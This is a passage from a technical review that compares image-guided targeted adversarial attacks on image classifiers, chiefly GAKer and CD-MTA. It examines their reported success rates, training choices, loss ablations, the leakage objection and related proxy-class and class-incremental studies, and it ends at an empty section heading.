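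In later comparisons with VGG-19 as the surrogate, Gonçalves and colleagues miscopied two of GAKer's results. They list 2.28% on ViT and 10.20% on DeiT, which are actually GAKer's result on CLIP and its overall average. The correct values are 0.51% on ViT and 2.55% on DeiT. Their own generator, CD-MTA, has since raised the white-box rate on unseen classes from 41.69% to 63.31% with ResNet-50.

GAKer's main advantage over per-image attacks is speed. It needs a single pass for each image, while SU needs 300 rounds. But SU's success rate from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is 83.15% on the known classes, and should be similar on the other 800 if the surrogate was trained on them. This is well above GAKer's 23.05%. Feature matching in the style of Sabour and colleagues would be a closer comparison, because it also starts from a target image and needs no label. Sun and colleagues didn't include it, so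 their results don't show how much the single pass lowers the success rate.

GAKer takes less time to train than other generators. Sun and colleagues consider a case where new target classes arrive in five batches of 200. C-GSP has to train again for each batch, which takes 370 hours in total, while GAKer trains once, for 132 hours. However, C-GSP would have trained on every class by the end, while GAKer would be targeting 800 of them without having trained on them.

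### The number and choice of training images

GAKer did poorly on unseen classes after training on only 10 or 50 known classes, and training on 500 helped little more than training on 200. Sun and colleagues tested every version on the same 10 known and 500 unseen classes, because adding harder targets to the test could hide an improvement.

However, using more classes also meant using more images. At 325 images per class, 10 classes supply 3,250 target images, 200 supply 65,000 and 500 supply 162,500. The poor results with few classes could be due to the small number of images, as Sun and colleagues suggest, or to their lack of variety. Training on 50 classes with all 1,300 images of each would separate the two explanations, because the total would be 65,000, the same as for 200 classes with 325 images each.

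The choice of classes also matters. Sun and colleagues report a gain of 16.5 points on ResNet-152 from using dissimilar classes, and they repeated the selection with different starting classes to check that the gain wasn't due to a lucky start. They describe this gain only for known classes. Dissimilar classes might also help with unseen ones by covering more of the range of possible features, but this result is not evidence for that.

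Using fewer than 325 images per class lowered the success rate, and using 650 or 1,300 also lowered it slightly. Sun and colleagues attribute the slight drop to image quality, because they take the clearest photographs first and a larger set therefore includes more blurred or partly hidden objects. A second test supports this explanation. They kept the number at 325, compared the photographs with the lowest loss, those with the highest loss and a random selection, and found that quality made a clear difference.

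These experiments also guided the final settings. Sun and colleagues chose 325 images per class because it gave the highest success rate on unseen classes, 41.69%, and the graph they used to choose α also includes unseen classes. Although the generator never trained on those classes, using their results to choose the settings probably makes the published rate slightly too high. A stricter test would use some of the 800 classes to choose the settings and report success only on the rest.

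### Differences among the unseen classes

GAKer's success rate averages 41.69%, but it varies widely between classes. Sun and colleagues plotted the rate for each of the 800 unseen classes and write that it exceeds 50% for most of them, while some are very hard to reach.

That description fits the average of 41.69% only if the hard classes are very hard. If just over half of the classes have rates above 50%, they contribute more than 25 points to the average. The other half can then contribute fewer than 17 points, so its rates must average below about 33%. If 60% of the classes exceeded 50%, the average for the remaining 40% would have to be even lower, at less than 30%.

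The difficult classes may be hard to reach by any method, perhaps because the surrogate easily confuses them with their neighbours. Or they may be the ones least like the 200 known classes, in which case GAKer would depend more on resemblance to its training targets than the average suggests. One could test these explanations by comparing each class's success rate with its similarity to the nearest known class, and by running a per-image attack on the same targets to measure how hard each one is without a generator. Sun and colleagues report the spread but not its cause, and leave the gap between known and unseen classes for further work.

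## Matching spatial features without class information

GAKer reduces the target image to a single list of features from the surrogate's last inner layer. Gonçalves and colleagues object that the surrogate has already learned the unseen classes, and that a generator relying on such class-level features tends to overfit to its known classes. Their generator, CD-MTA (2025), also takes a target image as its second input, but it computes the image's features itself, keeps them in a grid, and learns by matching feature maps from the middle of the surrogate.

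### One encoder for both images

CD-MTA's generator consists of an encoder, an injection module and a decoder. The encoder processes the source image, such as a panda, and the target image, such as a fish, separately but with the same weights. Its three convolutional layers turn a 224 by 224 image into a grid of 56 by 56 positions with 256 features each. That makes 802,816 numbers for the fish, compared with the 2,048 that GAKer takes from ResNet-50. Because the weights are shared, a feature that responds to curved edges in the panda image also responds to them in the fish image, and the two grids line up position by position.

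The encoder is too short to recognise a fish. Its first layer combines patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the second extends them to 9 by 9, and the third to 13 by 13. Each position in the grid therefore reflects about 0.3% of the picture, perhaps a few scales or the edge of a fin, although some normalisation also uses averages over larger areas. What the surrogate has learned about whole objects can influence the generator only through the training loss. After training, the attacker no longer needs the surrogate, whereas GAKer needs it for every new target image.

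The injection module combines the two grids, and the decoder enlarges the result to the size of the source image. As in C-GSP, the decoder ends with a tanh function that keeps the perturbation within the budget.

### Injection by position

The injection module uses a technique called SPADE, short for spatially-adaptive denormalisation. Park, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Image Synthesis with Spatially-Adaptive Normalization*, developed it to turn a map of labelled regions, such as "sky" and "grass", into a realistic picture. CD-MTA replaces the map with the target image's features. At each position, it computes

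z′ = γ · (z_s − μ_s) / σ_s + β

Here z_s is the list of source features at that position, and μ_s and σ_s are its mean and standard deviation. γ and β each have one number per feature, and small convolutional layers compute them from the target's features at and around the same position.

This example uses invented numbers and four features instead of 256. The source features are (1, 3, 1, 3) at each of two positions. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalizing them gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). The target image shows part of a fish at the first position and plain background at the second.

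| Target image at this position | γ | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (3, 2, −1, 1) |
| Background | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1, 1) |

At the fish position, the zeros in γ remove two of the source's features and β supplies new values for them. At the other position, the source's features do not change.

If the module first averaged the target's features over the whole picture, it would have a single γ and a single β and would have to treat both positions alike. *Adaptive instance normalisation*, an older technique for giving a photograph the style of a painting, has this limit because it transfers only the mean and variance of each feature across all positions (*Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, 2017). Unlike SPADE, this technique can't distinguish the strips (5, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 5), which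 stood for a fish on the left and a fish on the right, because they have the same mean and variance.

The original version by Park and colleagues computes one mean and one standard deviation per feature, across all positions and all images in a batch. CD-MTA instead computes them across the features at each position. This puts every position of the source on the same scale, so a high-contrast area such as the panda's eye patches doesn't outweigh a plain one.

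The other difference is in the input used to compute γ and β. Park and colleagues attribute much of SPADE's success to leaving its label map unnormalised. If a map shows only sky, a convolution gives the same value everywhere, and a common type of normalisation would then subtract that value and leave only zeros. A map of only grass would give the same result, so the two would be indistinguishable. CD-MTA normalises the target's features before computing γ and β, so it loses part of this advantage. The loss may be small, because photographs are rarely uniform and CD-MTA's type of normalisation preserves some differences between features even in uniform ones.

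Gonçalves and colleagues credit the spatial information for CD-MTA's success on unfamiliar classes, but their ablations vary only the losses and the surrogate's layer, not the injection module. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. Success dropped when they replaced 2D-TGAF's two-dimensional code with a list of text features, but they used known classes and a class loss. A direct test would train CD-MTA with γ and β averaged over all positions and everything else unchanged.

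### Matching the surrogate's feature maps

CD-MTA's main loss is

L_feat = 1 − cos(f(x′), f(x_t))

where x′ is the altered image, x_t is the target image, and f gives the surrogate's feature map in a chosen middle layer. With ResNet-50, maps of 14 by 14 positions worked best in the layer experiment described earlier. The best size may differ between networks. The attack's code, which tgoncalv published as *Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Attack (CD-MTA)* on GitHub, applies the loss to layer 38 of a VGG-19 by default. In the usual numbering of that network, this layer still has 28 by 28 positions.

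The formula treats each map as one long list, so position matters. The two fish strips have a cosine of zero, although their averages are equal. Older attacks that compared feature grids this way worked less well when an object was in a different place. This affects CD-MTA less because the generator receives the layout of the target image and can learn to produce the fish's features where that image shows the fish. Gonçalves and colleagues show VGG-19 feature maps for a few altered images with unseen target classes, and the strong areas line up with those of the target image.

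However, matching a middle layer doesn't ensure the right class, even when the cosine is perfect. A cosine of 1 means only that f(x′) = c · f(x_t) for some positive number c. In GAKer, a single linear layer follows, so the factor c scales all logits alike (apart from added constants) and their order stays the same. In CD-MTA, many layers follow, and they add constants and cut off negative values. Suppose one later unit computes

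max(0, f − 2)

If f is 3 for the target image, the output is 1. If the altered image matches it at half strength, f is 1.5 and the output is 0. CD-MTA's loss therefore lacks the direct link to the reported class that GAKer's has, but it provides feedback from about 200,000 numbers instead of 2,048 when the surrogate is ResNet-50.

Removing class labels from the loss is also not enough to make a generator work for new targets. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator to bring the features of altered images close to those of one chosen "threat image". The features come from a publicly available pre-trained encoder, which other people may build their own classifiers on. The attack needs no list of classes, but the threat image affects the generator only through the loss, so the attacker would have to retrain the generator for a different threat image. CD-MTA avoids this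 by also giving the target image to the generator as input.

### Recovering the target from the altered image

The second loss, L_fr, uses the generator's own encoder. After the decoder produces the altered panda image, the training program passes it through the encoder and compares the resulting features with the encoder's features for the fish. The loss is low when the two sets of features are similar. Gonçalves and colleagues added it to make the generator less dependent on the surrogate.

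The training program freezes the encoder for this loss. When Gonçalves and colleagues applied the total loss to the whole generator, the encoder failed to learn to extract features from target images. They attribute this to a conflict between its inputs, since the main loss requires useful features from clean photographs while the second loss sends altered images through the same layers. The same failure could also come from a shortcut in which the encoder gives identical features for every image, so that the features match perfectly but contain no information about the target.

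Freezing the encoder removes the shortcut, but the gradient still passes back through it to the altered image, and from there to the decoder and the injection module, just as it passes through the frozen surrogate. The second loss therefore updates only the decoder and the injection module, while the main loss updates the whole generator. The encoder acts as an additional surrogate, but it has no classes and responds mostly to small patches. Features of small patches are probably hard to imitate within the perturbation budget, as Sabour and colleagues found with the early layers of CaffeNet.

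### Results on the 800 unseen classes

Gonçalves and colleagues trained CD-MTA on the same 200 known classes as GAKer. The table below shows the two generators' targeted success rates on the unseen classes, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last two columns give each rate as a percentage of the same generator's rate on ResNet-50.

| Victim model | GAKer | CD-MTA | GAKer, relative to ResNet-50 | CD-MTA, relative to ResNet-50 |
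|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (white-box) | 41.69 | 63.31 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-152 | 23.05 | 56.90 | 55 | 90 |
| EfficientNet | 13.40 | 48.17 | 32 | 76 |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.80 | 34.64 | 57 | 55 |
| VGG-19 | 26.02 | 33.40 | 62 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet | 11.49 | 18.86 | 28 | 30 |
| Inception-v3 | 5.85 | 7.04 | 14 | 11 |
| DeiT | 4.99 | 15.09 | 12 | 24 |
| ViT | 1.44 | 8.87 | 3 | 14 |

CD-MTA outperforms GAKer on every model. On DenseNet-121, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, its examples keep about the same share of their white-box success rate as GAKer's when transferred, or slightly less. Its lead on these models comes from reaching unseen classes more often on the white-box model. On ResNet-152, EfficientNet and the two vision transformers, its examples also transfer better.

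The advantage holds for the other surrogates. Averaged over the eight victims other than the surrogate, CD-MTA reaches 27.9% from ResNet-50, 28.5% from DenseNet-121 and 19.1% from VGG-19, compared with 13.8%, 13.8% and 6.8% for GAKer. The 6.8% figure uses GAKer's correct results on ViT and DeiT, which the CD-MTA paper miscopied. The error understated CD-MTA's advantage. Its 5.68% on ViT is eleven times GAKer's correct rate, but only two and a half times the miscopied one. The paper also miscopied C-GSP's results on these two models, but this makes no substantive difference because Sun and colleagues measured 0.04% on both.

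Most of the GAKer figures in this comparison are identical to those Sun and colleagues published, so GAKer and CD-MTA probably weren't tested in exactly the same way. Sun and colleagues chose each unseen target image from ten fairly clear photographs of the class. Gonçalves and colleagues say only that they chose random pairs of images from different classes, which would make CD-MTA's task harder. The example command in tgoncalv's code also takes the source images from the 800 unseen classes, although the generator was trained only on source images from known classes.

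With VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, CD-MTA has a slightly higher success rate on ResNet-152 than on ResNet-50. This is puzzling because in Sun and colleagues' tests with the same surrogates, every attack that did better than random answers had a lower success rate on ResNet-152. The two groups could have used differently trained copies of ResNet-152, which could explain the discrepancy. But CGNC, which Gonçalves and colleagues retrained and tested themselves, also did worse on ResNet-152, so the reason may lie in CD-MTA. The discrepancy matters because Gonçalves and colleagues use ResNet-152 to illustrate CD-MTA's lead over GAKer, which is 24.91 points on that model when VGG-19 is the surrogate.

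EfficientNet and GoogLeNet allow a cleaner comparison. Sun and colleagues didn't test them, so the GAKer figures must come from a separate run. CD-MTA outperforms GAKer on both models with all three surrogates. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, for example, CD-MTA reaches 41.47% on EfficientNet, compared with 15.00% for GAKer.

Gonçalves and colleagues don't report CD-MTA's success rate on its known classes, so the gap between known and unseen classes can't be calculated. A known-class rate of 65% on ResNet-50 would mean the generator had almost closed the gap, while 95% would mean the gap was still large, though smaller than GAKer's. CD-MTA's success rates on unseen classes are also well below GAKer's on known classes. From ResNet-50, GAKer succeeds on known targets 83.36% of the time against ResNet-152 and 50.31% against DeiT, compared with 56.90% and 15.09% for CD-MTA on unseen targets.

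### The contribution of each loss

The main loss accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. When Gonçalves and colleagues trained with only the second loss and used ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the success rate was 0.10% on ResNet-50, which is what random answers would give, and at most 0.72% on any other model. If the encoder stayed frozen in this run, it kept its random starting weights, and the generator could learn only to imitate features that no classifier uses.

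Adding the second loss to the main one changed the targeted success rates as follows, in per cent.

| Surrogate | Losses | Surrogate itself | Average of eight other models | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | main only | 65.81 | 17.3 | 4.09 | 11.55 |
| VGG-19 | both | 62.94 | 19.1 | 5.68 | 12.13 |
| ResNet-50 | main only | 63.31 | 25.8 | 4.08 | 7.89 |
| ResNet-50 | both | 63.31 | 27.9 | 8.87 | 15.09 |
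| DenseNet-121 | main only | 53.13 | 28.3 | 10.17 | 13.17 |
| DenseNet-121 | both | 52.65 | 28.5 | 10.78 | 13.29 |

With VGG-19 as the surrogate, adding the second loss lowers the rate on VGG-19 and raises it on all the other models, as expected if this loss makes the perturbations less specific to the surrogate. With ResNet-50, it roughly doubles the rates on the two transformers but adds less than a point on most convolutional networks. With DenseNet-121, it makes almost no difference.

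The effect is just as uneven outside ImageNet. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the second loss raised the success rate against one classifier of car models from 6.08% to 15.59%, but added less than 0.2 percentage points against the bird classifiers. The paper gives one figure per setting, without repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The generator feature maps in Gonçalves and colleagues' paper suggest that the second loss weakens the traces of the source image more than it strengthens those of the target.

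### Several surrogates at once

Because CD-MTA uses the surrogate only in the loss, the attacker can train against several by adding up their cosines:

L_feat = 1 − Σ cos(f_i(x′), f_i(x_t))

Each surrogate i has its own layer. The formula compares each feature map only with another from the same network, so map sizes can differ between surrogates. Gonçalves and colleagues say that GAKer's design doesn't allow multiple surrogates, since its generator takes its input from one surrogate. But that input wouldn't prevent the attacker from using more surrogates in GAKer's loss.

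They trained CD-MTA on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 together and report an average increase of 10% on the unseen ImageNet classes, apparently meaning percentage points. But the average covers all the classifiers, including the three surrogates. With one surrogate, eight of the nine models are black-box victims, and with three, only six are. Suppose the joint generator did as well on each surrogate as a generator trained on that surrogate alone. Compared with training on ResNet-50 alone, the rate would rise from 34.64% to 52.65% on DenseNet-121 and from 33.40% to 62.94% on VGG-19. Spread over nine models, these two increases come to

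(18.0 + 29.5) / 9 ≈ 5.3 points

The same calculation gives 5.9 points when DenseNet-121 is the single surrogate and 7.3 when VGG-19 is. More than half of the reported gain could therefore come from turning two victims into surrogates. The gain of about 5% on photographs of birds, cars and aircraft is better evidence of transfer, because none of the victim models in that test was a surrogate.

### Training time

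With VGG-19 as the surrogate, CD-MTA trained in about 72.5 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card, and GAKer took about 205 hours on the same card. Sun and colleagues reported 132 hours for GAKer, but they used a newer card, the RTX 4090. CD-MTA needs 50 epochs instead of GAKer's 20, but each takes 1.45 hours instead of 10.25.

CD-MTA trains faster partly because its loss requires less computation. For each pair of images, GAKer runs the altered image, the perturbation and the target image through almost the whole surrogate, while CD-MTA runs only the altered image and the target image and can stop at the middle layer. This probably doesn't account for all of the sevenfold difference in time per epoch, so the generators or the code probably also differ in speed.

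If every method used 65,000 pairs per epoch, as the paper states, CD-MTA trained on 3.25 million pairs in total and GAKer on 1.3 million, even though CD-MTA took less time to train. Some of CD-MTA's higher success rate could come from the extra pairs, and training both methods on the same number would show how much.

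## What counts as an unseen class

In the ImageNet tests of GAKer and CD-MTA, the generator was not trained on the 800 unseen classes, but the surrogate and most of the victim models were. An attack that works here may still fail when the target class is also new to the surrogate or the victim.

The class may also be new to the surrogate, if none of the surrogate's training pictures had that label. It may belong to a victim with a different list of classes from the surrogate's. Or the victim may learn more classes after the attacker has made the adversarial example. One of these conditions can hold without the others. "Indigo bunting" is an ImageNet class and also one of the 200 birds in the dataset that Gonçalves and colleagues used. If an attacker targets this class, the bird classifier has a different list of classes from an ImageNet surrogate, but the surrogate has already learned to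 recognize the bird.

Three other studies test conditions that the ImageNet experiments leave out. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have…*, attacked victims that shared no classes with the surrogate, using related "proxy" classes in place of the target. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who present the SAE attack in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples keep working while the victim learns new classes. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, the attacker uses TDAA on a public encoder without knowing which classes the victim will build on top of it.

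| Test | Did a generator train on the target? | Had the surrogate learned the target class? | Victim's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAKer and CD-MTA on 800 ImageNet classes | no | yes | same as the surrogate's |
| GAKer and CD-MTA on other datasets | no | for some targets | different |
| Proxy classes, ImageNet split in two | no generator | no | different |
| Proxy classes, ImageNet to Places365 | no generator | for 8 of 20 targets | mostly different |
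| SAE | no generator | yes | grow from 10 to 100 |
| TDAA | yes, on one fixed image | attacker and victim share an encoder | unknown to the attacker |

### The leakage objection

Gonçalves and colleagues object that part of GAKer has already been trained on the "unknown" classes in its tests, because GAKer uses its surrogate model to extract features from the target image. If the target is a fish, the surrogate has been trained on about 1,300 labelled pictures of that kind of fish to distinguish it from 999 other classes. The victim model distinguishes the same classes and was normally trained on the same pictures.

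The objection concerns the victim's training data, not the target image. An attacker can have a picture of the target class without access to that data. *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack that queries the victim and uses no surrogate, assumes that the attacker has one or more pictures that the victim assigns to the target class, but none of the victim's training data. Gonçalves and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where someone who wants to impersonate a particular person knows who that person is and can find a photograph. Access to the training set is a much stronger assumption. Writing about the narrow goal of targeted attacks in 2023, Wang and colleagues called this assumption impractical, although most targeted attacks relied on it.

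One could reply that an attacker may well have a suitable surrogate. Anyone can download a classifier trained on ImageNet, and models that cover a much broader range of concepts are also public. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes UnivIntruder, a targeted attack that needs only CLIP, the class names and a public set of unrelated pictures. It reached success rates of up to 99.4% on normally trained models without access to the victim model or its dataset. When CLIP couldn't recognize a concept by name, as few as four pictures per class gave success rates above 90%.

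This reply works if the question is how much harm an attacker could do. Someone with an ImageNet classifier can use GAKer to attack other ImageNet classifiers and target new classes without retraining the generator. But the reply doesn't show that GAKer can handle a class that its surrogate wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues write that their training adapts to unknown classes, including those from other datasets, and they warn against relying on keeping the dataset and model secret for security. Their tests on the 800 ImageNet classes can't support either point, because the surrogate and most of the victims were trained on the same dataset.

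CD-MTA avoids part of the problem. Suppose the surrogate, ResNet-50, learned a feature that responds to fins, mainly from fish, and the generator has never trained on a fish as a target. GAKer can use this feature to process a photograph of a fish during the attack, whereas CD-MTA uses its own short encoder. During training, however, CD-MTA's loss pushes the generator to match the surrogate's middle-layer features. If the tail of an aeroplane also activates the fin feature, CD-MTA can learn to produce that feature from pictures of aeroplanes. The surrogate's training on fish may therefore still help, though less directly.

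Gonçalves and colleagues go too far when they write that CD-MTA uses no pretrained information about the ImageNet target classes. Training the surrogate on only the 200 known classes would show how much this information helps each generator. If GAKer's success rate fell sharply and CD-MTA's barely changed, this would support the objection to GAKer and show that CD-MTA largely avoids it. Tests on other datasets remove much of the surrogate's advantage, but they also change the images, the victim models and how fine-grained the classes are.

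### Birds, cars and aircraft

The two generators differ most clearly on three datasets with very specific classes of birds, aircraft and cars. Gonçalves and colleagues gave the trained CD-MTA source and target images from these datasets and attacked three networks trained on each one. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CD-MTA had these targeted success rates, in per cent.

| Dataset | Random answers | ResNet-50 | SENet-154 | SE-ResNet-101 |
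|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 200 classes | 0.5 | 9.07 | 10.68 | 8.37 |
| Aircraft, 100 classes | 1.0 | 13.37 | 21.11 | 10.45 |
| Cars, 196 classes | 0.5 | 8.87 | 17.12 | 10.36 |

GAKer's rates are near 1% or below on all of them, about what random answers would give. CD-MTA's rates are at least ten times that baseline and average 12.2%, a little under half of its 27.9% average on black-box victims with unseen ImageNet classes. GAKer's average is more than nine tenths lower than its ImageNet average of 13.8%.

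The leakage objection predicts this result, but the result doesn't prove that leakage is the whole reason. ImageNet has a class for airliners but none for particular aircraft models, so training on it does little to separate a Boeing from an Airbus in the surrogate's final features. GAKer might therefore fail on aircraft even if the surrogate had been trained on thousands of pictures of both. CD-MTA learns from the middle layers, which keep more of the small differences in shape and texture. If this explanation is right, GAKer benefits on ImageNet because the surrogate has learned to make the same distinctions as the victim, and training on similar pictures alone would not be enough.

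CD-MTA's success rates also depend on the surrogate, ranging from 10.75% to 20.16% with DenseNet-121 and from 4.83% to 16.63% with VGG-19. Similarity between the surrogate and victim architectures seems to help less than it did on ImageNet. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the easiest victim on every dataset is SENet-154, not the ResNet-50 trained on that dataset.

### Scores below 10% with ten classes

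Gonçalves and colleagues also tested CD-MTA on four datasets with broader classes. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 each contain ten kinds of animals and vehicles, SVHN contains the ten digits in photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The table gives targeted success rates, in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The last column is for the version trained with only the second loss, which succeeded no more often than chance on its ImageNet surrogate.

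| Dataset | Random answers | CD-MTA | CD-MTA, second loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 11.76 | 3.03 |
| STL-10 | 10 | 6.69 | 4.50 |
| SVHN | 10 | 19.26 | 6.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 4.02 | 0.83 |

On STL-10, CD-MTA scores lower than it would if the victim guessed at random. The victim often still classifies the altered image correctly, and each correct answer counts as a failed attack because the source image never belongs to the target class. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the target image pushed the victim away from the target class.

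The formula for an attack that ignores its target, e / (K − 1), gives a better comparison, with e as the victim's error rate on the altered images and K as the number of classes. With ten classes, an attack that causes 60% errors without steering them would score

0.60 / 9 = 6.7%

CD-MTA's 6.69% success rate on STL-10 could therefore come entirely from general damage to the images, or partly from steering towards the target. The success rate alone can't distinguish between these cases without knowing how many images the victim misclassified. If it misclassified only 20% of them, an attack without steering would score 2.2%, so a score of 6.69% would mean that a third of the errors landed on the target, three times the expected share. In either case, CD-MTA fails to produce the chosen class on STL-10 more than nine times out of ten.

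The version with only the second loss is a rough control. CD-MTA beats it by 2.2 points on STL-10, 8.7 on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on SVHN. But the control may also cause fewer errors, so some of the difference may not come from steering.

Some of the scores are high enough to be informative without the error rate. Since the error rate e can't exceed 1, an attack that ignores its target can't average more than 1/9, or 11.1%, with ten evenly spread targets. CD-MTA's 11.76% on CIFAR-10 is barely above this limit, and its 8.95% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate is below it. On CIFAR-100, the limit is 1/99, or about 1%, and CD-MTA reaches four times that, so its CIFAR-100 score is better evidence of steering than its CIFAR-10 score, despite being lower.

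SVHN gives the highest score, 19.26%, well above the 11.1% limit. However, ones are much more common than nines in house numbers. If the targets had the same uneven frequencies, an attack that turned most pictures into a "1" could exceed the limit without using the target image. Averaging the success rate over the ten digits with equal weight would prevent this.

On the same dataset, GAKer scored 2.00% and CGNC 9.87%. Neither score is evidence of steering. If both attacks ignored the target, these scores would correspond to error rates of 18% and 89%, so CGNC's higher score may only mean that it damages the pictures more. Gonçalves and colleagues report that CD-MTA outperforms earlier methods by up to 17.26 points across datasets. That figure matches its lead over GAKer on SVHN, where GAKer is a weak baseline. CD-MTA exceeds the 11.1% limit by about 8 points.

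These datasets also differ in how new their classes are to the surrogate. Gonçalves and colleagues state that the attack had no prior knowledge of the target classes, but ImageNet has many classes of dogs, cats, ships and trucks, and STL-10's pictures come from the ImageNet database. Digits have no ImageNet class. Relative to random answers, CD-MTA does best on the digits and worst on STL-10, so a familiar subject is evidently not enough for success. The results may reflect differences in how easily a perturbation changes each victim model's answers.

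### Attacking through a related class

Inkawhich and colleagues made sure that the surrogate had never learned the target class. They look for a surrogate class that the victim confuses with the target. To find one, the attacker sends the victim ordinary pictures of the surrogate's classes and counts how often it gives each label. If the victim labels many lizards as "snake", "lizard" becomes the proxy class for "snake". The attacker then alters a picture of a panda to look like a lizard to the surrogate, hoping the victim will label it "snake".

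For this first step, the attacker has to query the victim, but only with unaltered pictures, and needs only the predicted labels. The pattern of confusion was similar across victim architectures and mostly intuitive, so Inkawhich and colleagues think a careful attacker could often guess the proxy without any queries.

For the second step, they compared two per-image attacks, MIM and FDA. MIM raises the surrogate's probability for the proxy class. FDA uses small additional networks that estimate from the surrogate's inner features whether an image belongs to the proxy class. It raises these estimates at several layers and pushes the features away from those of the source image. Both attacks used two surrogates together and ran for 10 rounds with a budget of 16.

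To build the test, they combined ImageNet classes into 30 groups of five, such as "snake" and "big cat", and gave 15 to the surrogates and the other 15 to six victims. In one version, the surrogates and victims both had some dogs, cats and vehicles, but of different kinds. In a harder version, the surrogates had all the dogs, and the victims had all the cats and road vehicles. The table gives average targeted success rates, in per cent, for some of the pairs. The last column applies e / (K − 1) to FDA's error rates, with K = 15, which is possible because the victims classified every source image correctly before the attack.

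| Test | Target | Proxy | MIM | FDA | Expected from FDA's errors alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | large vehicle | small vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 | 5.4 |
| Easier | snake | lizard | 12.3 | 56.5 | 5.0 |
| Easier | beetle | insect | 8.1 | 32.0 | 4.9 |
| Easier | large vehicle | boat | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Harder | spider | insect | 7.0 | 44.4 | 4.0 |
| Harder | fungus | fruit | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

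A targeted attack can therefore reach a class that the surrogate never learned, as long as the surrogate has learned a similar enough class. FDA's rates for the successful pairs are far above what its errors alone would produce. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that FDA beats MIM because it depends less on the surrogate's class boundaries, which are irrelevant to a victim with other classes. The results for CD-MTA are consistent with this, since it also worked best when it matched features from the surrogate's middle layers. The comparison with FDA may be somewhat unfair to MIM, however, because attacks with a class loss often need many more than 10 rounds.

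A strong link between two classes doesn't guarantee success. Inkawhich and colleagues tested only pairs that the victim model often confused, but making an image resemble a boat hardly ever made the model label it "large vehicle". Success also depends on the source image. With "lizard" as the proxy for "snake", the attack succeeded 84% of the time on pictures of monkeys and 32% of the time on pictures of clothing.

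They also attacked classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scenes, using ImageNet networks as surrogates. Of the 20 targets they chose, eight had an equivalent in ImageNet. FDA's average success rate was about 44% on those eight and about 26% on the other 12. Among the 12, "campsite" reached 59.5% with mountain tents as the proxy, while "hot spring" reached only 6.6% with geysers. The attack can therefore still work when the surrogate lacks the exact class, but its success rate is lower. These averages come from targets with promising proxies, and would probably be lower for scenes chosen at random.

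A generator steered by an image might find such proxies on its own. If a photograph of an unfamiliar bird activates the same features as several ImageNet birds, the generator may produce a mixture of patterns it has already learned. This would help explain how CD-MTA succeeds on some bird classes, but not its result on digits. Comparing the success rate for each bird class with its similarity to the nearest ImageNet class would test this.

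### Victims that gain classes

Some classifiers keep learning after deployment. In class-incremental learning, a classifier trains on new classes in stages and must still recognize the earlier ones. Each update can shift the boundaries of the old classes, so an altered image of a panda that the classifier labelled "bicycle" before an update may get a different label afterwards.

Liu, Liu and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 and a set of 100 ImageNet classes into ten groups of ten, and trained the victim model on one group at a time. The attacker can inspect the first version of the model, which has ten classes, and must build a perturbation that still works on later versions. Their attack, SAE, builds a single perturbation for all source images. It uses CLIP to move the altered images towards the target's name and away from the names of the other classes, and uses the first version's gradient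 to push them towards the target. It leaves out training images that already resemble the target class.

The next table gives the targeted success rate, in per cent, averaged over the ten stages of learning, ten targets and nine ways of training the victim.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | 50.07 | 29.71 |
| UnivIntruder | 32.49 | 2.11 |
| MIM | 21.64 | 20.84 |
| AIM | 19.32 | 2.33 |
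| GAKer | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| CGNC | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Without the first stage, SAE's average over the two datasets is 35.45%. SAE therefore keeps some of its effect as the victim learns, though the attacker gets considerable help from a budget of 32, twice the usual one, and from knowing the names of all the classes that the victim will learn later. Reducing the budget to 16 lowered the average on CIFAR-100 from 77.37% to 54.15% for one target, "skyscraper".

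The results for GAKer and CGNC provide little evidence about the effect of new classes. GAKer had already failed at the first stage, before the victim learned any new classes. Each figure is an average over ten stages, so the success rate at the first stage can be at most ten times as high. For GAKer, that is 6.2% on CIFAR-100 and 2.3% on the ImageNet classes, less than the 10% that random answers would give with ten classes.

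SAE's results depend heavily on how the victim learns. On CIFAR-100, SAE averaged 85.30% when the victim used PodNet, which keeps the inner features close to those of the previous version, but only 9.38% when the victim was simply retrained on each new group. However, the retrained victim forgets its old classes and classifies only about 26% of unaltered pictures correctly, so it may no longer recognise real pictures of the target either. The features that help a classifier retain its old classes may also keep old adversarial examples working.

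In all of these tests, the target is one of the first ten classes, and the classes added later are competing classes. It remains open whether an attacker can target a class that the victim model has not yet learned. An attacker could at least try this with an image-guided generator, which needs only a picture of the future class.

### Encoders whose task is unknown

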